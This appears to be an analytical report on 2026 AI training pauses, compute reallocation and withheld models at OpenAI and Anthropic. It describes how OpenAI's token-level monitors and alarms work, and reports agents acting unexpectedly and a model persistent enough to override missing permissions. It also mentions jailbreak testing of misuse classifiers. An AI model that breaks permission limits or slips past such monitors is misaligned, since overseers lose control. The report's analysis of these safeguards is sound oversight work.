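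On August 14, before disclosing these pauses, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That statement and the later disclosure can both be true if "pause" in the first meant stopping work on a whole model, not just some of its training tasks. But people who read only the August 14 statement could easily have concluded that Anthropic had not paused anything.

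The November delay affected pretraining, an earlier and larger stage of the work. It was to last at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. More than 100 technical staff moved from the RL, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Most of the teams reassigned in April had already gone back, so the two moves did not put 250 people on safety work permanently.

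The company planned to use the time to clean its training data and environments, replace some outside software with its own, and build highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

Anthropic also began a trial of its 14-day waiting period. Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wanted the law to require. During those two weeks, staff can still study the new model and continue capability research with older ones.

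### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence that the other three labs, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are holding back for safety. On September 2, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, after OpenAI, which implies that the other three had not yet announced one. They had reasons to consider it, since Axios reported in August that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents.

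Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the summer's petition for slower development, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk later supported Amodei's call for pacing. But a lab can support a slowdown for everyone without changing its own plans. The case that labs are voluntarily holding back training therefore rests on OpenAI and Anthropic, and their pauses don't show that the other three labs did the same.

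### What the safety frameworks required

Most of these pauses were the companies' own decisions. The table lists the main ones, with the reason for each.

| Step | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shut down its training container service | Not disclosed, with partial service restored "fairly quickly" | Response to a breach |
| OpenAI stopped RL on models meant for release | Two weeks | Company's decision |
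| OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | Open-ended, and still in force on August 18 | Company's decision |
| OpenAI restricted work with Astra | Until each workload met the new security standard | Possible Critical level under the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September | Unclear | Reports of unexpected behaviour by agents |
| Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | About a month | Company's decision |
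| Anthropic stopped using higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Company's decision after incidents |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Company's decision |
| Anthropic adopted a waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Voluntary trial |

Only the limits on Astra came directly from a threshold in a safety framework, but OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level. In a statement quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI said "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

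OpenAI has said that its wider slowdown required an approach that went beyond its current framework. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical, and the company is rewriting it. The law did not provide the missing rules either. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework included internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

Anthropic had loosened its framework by the time of its pauses. Attack of the Fanboy reported that, after the February revision, the company promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under this promise, Anthropic could continue if it judged the risk to be significant but thought OpenAI was slightly ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors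 were "blazing ahead".

Amodei said the November delay happened because Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models, and did not yet meet it. That is some evidence of caution, because the company raised its own standard when doing so would delay its work. But it could also lower that standard later.

OpenAI has begun to turn some of its decisions into regular procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that labs prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that under the guidelines, a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes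 a dissenting report. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Training also stops automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. The veto should make it easier for one worried leader to stop a run without having to persuade the others. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI and could face the same pressure to keep up with rivals.

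### Forced, self-interested or sincere?

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "under duress", which fairly describes the July 20 shutdown. Any company that found an intruder in its systems would probably turn off the affected service, whatever it thought about the future of AI. The hold on the largest RL run is harder to explain that way, because it continued after the two-week pause ended and depended on evidence about how models behaved. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

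Anthropic has a stronger reply to this criticism. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the November delay, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". The claim is believable because the company had reported its own incidents four months earlier. But in September, the Hugging Face attack was one of his two main reasons for wanting a slower pace. The summer's incidents therefore influenced the decision, even though Anthropic was not stopping work to repair a particular breach.

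Several senior members of OpenAI's safety staff had recently left when the company announced its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without the pause. Competition for staff usually gives labs a reason to hurry, but here it may have given OpenAI a business reason to slow down, which is compatible with a sincere concern for safety.

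Other critics see the pauses as public relations. Nolan observed that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings, and seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Anthropic had already drawn this criticism in June, when The Next Web pointed out that the company had withheld its strongest model for safety reasons, then released a version of it four days before filing to go public.

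The timing of the November delay doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. A company that wanted its caution to attract buyers would have had reason to announce it before the sale. But Anthropic may have preferred not to announce a delay while it was selling shares. Amodei said only that the decision was recent.

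ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. This suggests that investors weren't greatly worried by the delay, but it isn't evidence that they liked it, because other news could have caused the rise. If investors generally tolerate delays of this length, labs can be more cautious than the argument from competition implies.

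David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns what the labs want from government, but a company that only wanted rules that hurt its rivals would have little reason to slow itself down first. Anthropic's delay is therefore some evidence against the charge, although a company might accept a six-week delay to get favourable laws. Critics can also point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a market leader could be expected to want. On the other hand, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with AI laws. A firm that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably have asked for compliance to shield it from liability.

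A shortage of chips could also have made caution easier. The week news emerged of Altman's talk of a joint pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute. A lab that is short of chips loses less by pausing a training run, since it can use them for customers or other research. This may help explain why a joint pause appealed to OpenAI in September, but it doesn't explain the summer's RL pause well, because that came before Astra's release.

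Some critics think the labs have done too little. Gizmodo accused both companies of "paying lip service" to the need for global limits while continuing their own development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

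A lab that slows down only a little can still be sincere about safety, as one reader argued in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a lab believes that fast development has an 80 percent chance of going well if it does the work, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If it stopped while the rival continued, it would expect to make the outcome worse. Such a lab would slow down a little and ask everyone to slow down more, as Anthropic has done. A lab that cared mainly about appearances might do the same, so the small size of a pause is poor evidence of whether a lab is sincere.

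Another reader of the post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on RL anyway. In that case, it would have given up very little. The best reply is that Anthropic also moved more than 100 people away from capability work, which would slow that work at any point in the cycle. Settling the question would require Anthropic's original training schedule and records of what its largest clusters ran between November and January, both of which embedded evaluators could check.

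## How much progress the 2026 pauses cost

A pause stops one kind of work, but the lab can move the freed chips and people to other work. If that work is nearly as useful, the lab loses little progress. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures that show where some of its chips went after it restricted Astra.

### Where OpenAI's chips went

In the week after the restrictions began on August 7, OpenAI cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent and gave its other models 17.2 percent more. The increase offset about 85 percent of the cut. These figures cover only the RL work that OpenAI analysed, not pretraining or the chips used to serve customers.

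OpenAI didn't publish the number of chips, but the percentages reveal the proportions. Let A be Astra's allocation before August 7 and B the other models' allocation. The other models gained 0.172B, which was 85 percent of Astra's loss of 0.592A:

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, so B ≈ 2.9A

The other models therefore already had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. Total use fell by the remaining 15 percent of Astra's loss, or about 0.09A, which is about 2 percent of the starting total of 3.9A. The table shows this change per 100 chips initially in use.

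| | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The 2 percent fall doesn't include the effect of OpenAI's earlier restrictions. RL compute had already dropped sharply after July 20, when the company shut down its container service and then paused RL on models meant for release. OpenAI called August's cut to Astra a "further" fall, and gave no figure for how much other work had replaced the work that stopped in July.

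Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra-class compute went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures rather than to ordinary research. If the last week of that period was typical, fewer than 13 of the 100 chips in the table were being used for ordinary Astra research when the new rules began. Some of the chips that moved to other models may therefore have gone from testing safeguards to improving capabilities.

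The August rules were meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure systems, and OpenAI did run Astra much less until those systems were ready. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had kept using the compute elsewhere, and took this to show the limits of what a safety restriction can achieve, even in a company that wants it to work. That would be fair if the rules had been meant to slow OpenAI down.

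### Why equal chip use need not mean equal progress

Researchers had presumably given Astra those chips because they expected to learn more from it than from other models. When they had to use the chips elsewhere, they turned to their second-best ideas. A training method that works on a weaker model may fail on Astra, so they might have to test it again later. Moving work to more secure systems also took engineers' time. But smaller models take less compute to run, and an experiment on one can sometimes teach researchers as much.

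In the table, Astra loses 15.1 chips and the other models gain 12.8. By a rough calculation, the lab loses about 2 percent of its RL research if the reassigned chips are just as useful in their new work, 9 percent if they are half as useful, and 15 percent if they are useless. If the new allocation had lasted for the 27 days from August 7 until OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the lab would have lost between about half a day and four days of RL research, in addition to whatever it lost in July.

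The two-week RL pause could have slowed progress more, because it stopped work on the models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI later said that the larger RL runs it held back for longer were for future versions of Astra. Some of the delay may therefore have affected those versions rather than the model customers received in September.

The released model was still very strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. These results rule out a large loss of capability from the restrictions, but not a small one, because a model so close to the maximum would have scored about the same after two more weeks of training.

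OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but this figure is similarly hard to interpret. It shows that many researchers kept working through the restrictions. However, the average covers only people who were running experiments, so a researcher whose work had stopped completely might not have been counted. It also counts a small test on an old model the same as a large one on Astra.

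### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's restrictions also required extra compute after work resumed. In the company's monitoring system, lightweight detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the whole system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

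When a lab has a fixed number of chips, monitoring leaves less compute for the work itself. If monitoring uses 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitors, then C = W + 0.2W, where C is the total compute available and W is the compute that goes to the work. So W = C/1.2, and the lab can do about 83 percent as much work as it could without monitoring.

The loss is smaller if only part of the lab's research needs monitoring. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and for RL training and evaluations that involve tools and use models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. If a share m of the lab's work needs monitoring, the same chips can do 1/(1 + 0.2m) as much work. The last column of the table applies Gan's square-root rule.

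| Share of work monitored | Work done with the same chips | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 100% | 83% | 91% |

A lab that monitors everything needs 20 percent more chips to do as much work as before. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2025, and compute growing at that rate would take about two months to rise by 20 percent. Monitoring would therefore put the lab up to about two months behind on compute. The lab wouldn't fall further behind unless monitoring came to need more compute relative to the work.

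Alarms can slow research further. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If many alarms take longer than that to resolve, researchers could lose time as well as chips. But OpenAI resumed some of its paused work only after it had added stronger controls, so monitoring also let it do research that it would otherwise have kept on hold.

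### What the AI Futures Project expects

The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model of AI development to estimate how pauses affect when much stronger AI arrives. Lifland reports the model's results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best people and fully automates it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

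The group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), an even more advanced stage.

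| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

In these results, a waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the later ones by about twice its length or slightly more. The delays add up because the lab has to wait again each time it improves its models. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, and Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the newest one.

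As a simplified example, suppose each new model would take 12 months of research without help from AI. The lab's current model doubles the pace of research, so the first new model takes six months. That model makes research four times as fast as it was without AI, so the second takes three months. The second makes research eight times as fast, so the third takes six weeks. The three new models take 10.5 months in total.

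Now suppose the lab must wait a month before using each new model in research. The first new model still takes six months. During the next month, the lab works at double the old pace and completes two months' worth of research. It does the other ten months' worth at four times the old pace, which takes 2.5 months, so the second model takes 3.5 months instead of three. By the same arithmetic, the third takes two months instead of 1.5. The two waits delay the third model by one month in total, because during each one the lab works at half the speed the new model would allow.

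In general, each wait sets progress back by its length multiplied by 1 − (old speed ÷ new speed), where the speeds are the rates of progress with the old and new models. If the new model is only a little better, waiting sets progress back very little.

The same formula helps explain how a six-week pretraining delay could set Anthropic back only two to three days. That would happen if the next model made research only 5 to 8 percent faster than the models Anthropic was already using. If the next model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose three weeks. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, but the example shows why its estimate depends on how much Anthropic can do without the delayed model. Researchers can keep improving older models with RL, and when pretraining starts in January they can use any better methods they have found since November.

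Lifland describes the estimates for the waiting periods as highly uncertain medians from wide distributions. The estimates for waits of 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. A lab that applied the rule only to major new models would wait less often. It could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements that each seemed too minor to count.

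Waiting periods should have their largest effects later, when new models speed up research more. A cap on the share of compute used for capability research, by contrast, slows a lab immediately, as elifland and romeo (2026) explain in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They would prefer to combine a cap with a waiting period if both were politically possible.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capability research at 15 percent of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid improvement driven by AI research on AI) by about a year. In the paper's illustration, cutting a lab's share of compute for capability research from 64 percent to 15 percent would reduce its speed by about half under Gan's square-root rule. The cap would also prevent a repeat of August, when OpenAI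 moved chips from one restricted model to capability research on others.

### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei is comparing six weeks with the gaps between companies when he calls it "very substantial", which is why his view seems to contradict an estimate of two to three days. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he added that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China.

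Amodei's figure describes the start of one training run, while the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would reach a dangerous level of ability. If Anthropic continued its research and made up most of the lost time, it could release its next model several weeks late and still reach that level only days later than it otherwise would have.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much of the lost time Anthropic can recover. Amodei expected smaller-scale research to make up some, but far from all, of the six weeks, which implies that Anthropic will still be weeks behind when it finishes its next model. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days implies that nearly all of the delay will have disappeared by the time AI becomes dangerous. Both could be right if Anthropic catches up after releasing that model. If it doesn't, the AI Futures Project's estimate is much too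 low.

Amodei also has some reason to emphasise the lost progress, since a large sacrifice makes Anthropic look more serious about safety. The AI Futures Project wants much stronger restrictions than a six-week delay, and a low estimate of the loss supports its case. Its figures for the 14-day wait weaken the concern that it is understating the loss, because Lifland calls that commitment "non-negligible" and considers it more important than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps it up.

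The largest estimate for a waiting period is five months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers a year in which Anthropic repeatedly interrupted its own training. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free AI use.

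The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the tasks, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The gap may exist because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

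The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that one large jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

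METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the largest factor. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that the pace had doubled, and the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

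Readers can't check much of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

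There is some reason to trust METR's judgement over Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa describes a private version of that report in which the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it acknowledged that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

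### Why the trend can't reveal the cost of a pause

The acceleration is evidence that the pauses did not halt Anthropic's progress. But the models METR assessed in October had mostly been in development before or during the summer, so some effects of the RL interruptions in July and August may appear only in later models. The pretraining delay began after METR finished its work.

Capability indexes also aren't precise enough to measure a short pause. On dprkay's version of the index, Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year. If all progress stopped for two weeks, the company would fall about 1.1 points behind that trend, which is less than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points dprkay found between models that appear to be versions of the same pretrained model. A delay of two to three days would be about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

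An independent index covering July to November would help check Anthropic's figures, but it would also have trouble detecting short pauses. Epoch AI tested for acceleration before the summer by fitting several kinds of trend to measures of capability, from a constant rate to exponential growth. Such tests can detect a lasting change of pace, but a brief pause followed by a quick recovery would barely show up in the results, especially now that the best models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

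### How a lab can speed up and still be below its ceiling

Better AI tools and more chips can raise a lab's maximum speed by more than new restraints slow it down, so a lab can speed up while falling further below its maximum. Suppose a lab moved at a speed of 1.0 in 2025 and could have moved at 1.05 without its safety measures. In 2026, better tools raise its maximum to 2.2, but new safety rules keep it to 1.9. The lab is now nearly twice as fast, but it has gone from 95 percent of its maximum to 86 percent. Over a year, the restraints reduce its progress by as much as it made in 3.6 months at its 2025 speed.

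A lab loses more progress from a complete halt when it is moving faster. At 1.9 times the old pace, a lab that stopped all research for six weeks would lose as much progress as it would have lost by stopping for more than 11 weeks in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic's pretraining delay sets it back much less than that because most of its research continued.

A limited supply of chips can also keep a lab below its potential, even when AI makes its researchers far more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the company's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Progress comes from using more compute in training and from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If training compute isn't growing faster than before, all of the acceleration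 must come from better methods.

Suppose half of the earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while compute still contributes 0.5, methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If compute contributed only a third of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

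Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labour matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments follows its old trend, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Ten is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported on average in informal polls, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

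If Cotra is right, AI has made each researcher about ten times as productive, but Anthropic's models are improving only twice as fast. More chips for experiments would then speed up progress further, so even without any safety pause, the company would be moving more slowly than it could if it bought more resources.

To estimate how much safety work slows Anthropic with its existing resources, outsiders would need to know how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion about the division.

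## Why finished models were held back

A lab can hold back a finished model without slowing its research, unlike when it pauses training. Labs said they delayed or restricted several finished models in 2026 because of safety concerns and government requests. But a lab might also withhold a model because it costs too much to serve or is worth more in-house than on sale.

### What each explanation predicts

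Outsiders can often see what a lab charges for a model, who can buy it and when a wider release follows, but they can't see the lab's motives.

| Reason for holding back | Price | Rate limits | Customers | Internal use | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Little effect | Little effect | Vetted users | Wide if the danger is misuse, limited if it is misalignment | When safeguards are good enough |
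| Too costly to serve | High | Tight for everyone | Whoever pays most | Rationed | When chips arrive or running costs fall |
| Government review | Little effect | Little effect | Those officials approve | Little effect | When officials agree |
| More useful in-house | Very high, if on sale at all | Tight | Few or none | Heavy | When a better model replaces it or a rival catches up |

How freely a lab can use an unreleased model internally depends on the kind of danger it is worried about. If the concern is misuse, where a person asks the model for help with something harmful such as a cyberattack, the lab can add classifiers to the finished model. These are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Meanwhile, the lab's own staff can use the model fairly freely. A misaligned model, which does harmful things nobody asked for, usually needs more training, and until then it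 is dangerous inside the lab too.

The reasons can also combine. An expensive model with dangerous skills would have both a high price and vetted customers.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to the *System Card*, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to hold the model back. Outsiders therefore can't check the decision against a published threshold.

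In an April memo to investors, OpenAI stressed how little compute Anthropic had, which suggested another reason for holding Mythos back. The model's price is consistent with that explanation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme for the model's first users, lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On June 9, Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, for $10 and $50. Even then, Anthropic was short of capacity. It included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra, and promised to restore it to the plans when it had enough capacity. Serving the more expensive Mythos to every subscriber in April would probably have been even harder.

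The choice of customers fits the safety explanation better than a chip shortage. Anthropic offered Mythos to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. A lab that only wanted to ration its chips would have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage, but this is weaker evidence that it had chips to spare, because $100 million was about 29 hours of sales at the company's revenue rate in early April.

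The June launch is a cleaner test because Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, which had classifiers, was open to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They had the same price and presumably cost about the same to run, so cost can't explain why only one was restricted. The price has since fallen further. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40, about a third of the April price, but access is still limited to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

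Safety therefore explains well why Mythos is still limited. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have launched it generally in April if it had had plenty of chips, since either the danger or the chip shortage could have been enough to prevent that.

The idea that Anthropic wanted to keep the model to itself has less support. Its staff had an early version from February 24 and, according to an Anthropic risk report, used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. But according to the table, we would also expect this if the worry were misuse. Anthropic then released a comparable model, Fable 5, nine weeks after the April announcement, and accepted a worse product to release it sooner. Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, and many cybersecurity requests, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the classifiers to affect fewer than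 5 percent of sessions and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Those classifiers were the safeguard Anthropic had said it was waiting for. Outside participants in a bug bounty tested them for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the filters on many kinds of request. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

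### Government requests and GPT-5.6

Anthropic had decided Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, but the US government disagreed. The model had been on sale for only three days when it was shut down on June 12, according to The Next Web. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the government had ordered restrictions on it. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apologised to customers and later restored access. By September 1, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale at the same base price, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

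On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Trump administration wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The officials were concerned about what the model could do if it were misused.

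This case fits the government explanation closely. A lab short of chips might have welcomed a slow start but would have wanted to choose its own customers. A lab that wanted the model for itself would not have planned a wider release after the preview. The request concerned customers' access, so it gave OpenAI no reason to stop its own researchers from using GPT-5.6.

The request can't have kept AI of that strength from the public for long, because OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, ten weeks after Altman's message. A ten-week delay would still be expensive for the company if Dean Ball is right about how quickly labs must earn back a model's cost.

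Within a month, the government restricted one company's model after its release and asked another company to limit a model before its release. It followed no established review procedure in either case. In November, Dario Amodei suggested that Congress could give a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Labs would then at least know in advance whom they had to satisfy.

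### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on September 28 that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released that month. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

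An agent that keeps trying when it hits an obstacle is more useful than one that gives up. But if the obstacle is a missing permission, the same persistence can lead it to break the rules. A misuse classifier won't reliably prevent this, because the user's request may be harmless. OpenAI would probably have to change the model itself.

Consistent with that, OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 25. If the company had only been waiting for chips, it could have launched GPT-6.1 unchanged once it had enough. But labs now update their models so often that OpenAI might have moved on to GPT-6.2 by then anyway.

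Compute may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI was already turning away new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, and a better version of Astra could have attracted more use. OpenAI also had a political reason to look careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out.

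Jain's explanation is the most specific and fits the evidence at least as well as the others. The delay hurt customers less than the restrictions on Mythos did, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. They waited at most about eight weeks for an improvement.

### Anthropic's autumn pause

The six-week delay in Amodei's November 30 essay applied to pretraining, which has to begin long before there is a model to release, but reports often confused it with a delay in release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay to a model's public release. Nolan (2026) explained that Anthropic had pushed back training, but the headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

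Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches and that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not name the models or say when the pause would end.

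The pause may have applied to a model stronger than Claude Fable 5.2, which was on general sale by November 25, five days before the essay. The pause could instead have delayed Fable 5.2 and already ended, but that is less likely because Amodei wrote that it would last "until we can improve" the classifiers.

Anthropic's continued sales to vetted users fit its explanation, since classifiers matter most when anyone can use a model. Its prices show no sign of an acute chip shortage. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5 in June, and a lab that couldn't meet demand would have little reason to cut its price. But competition could have forced the cut, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same. And if the withheld model is much larger than Fable 5.2, it could be too expensive to serve widely even with good classifiers.

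Anthropic's September promise to interrupt fewer medical and biology questions is consistent with what Amodei wrote about the classifiers, because a classifier can raise fewer false alarms and still be too weak for the next model.

### The gap between internal and public models

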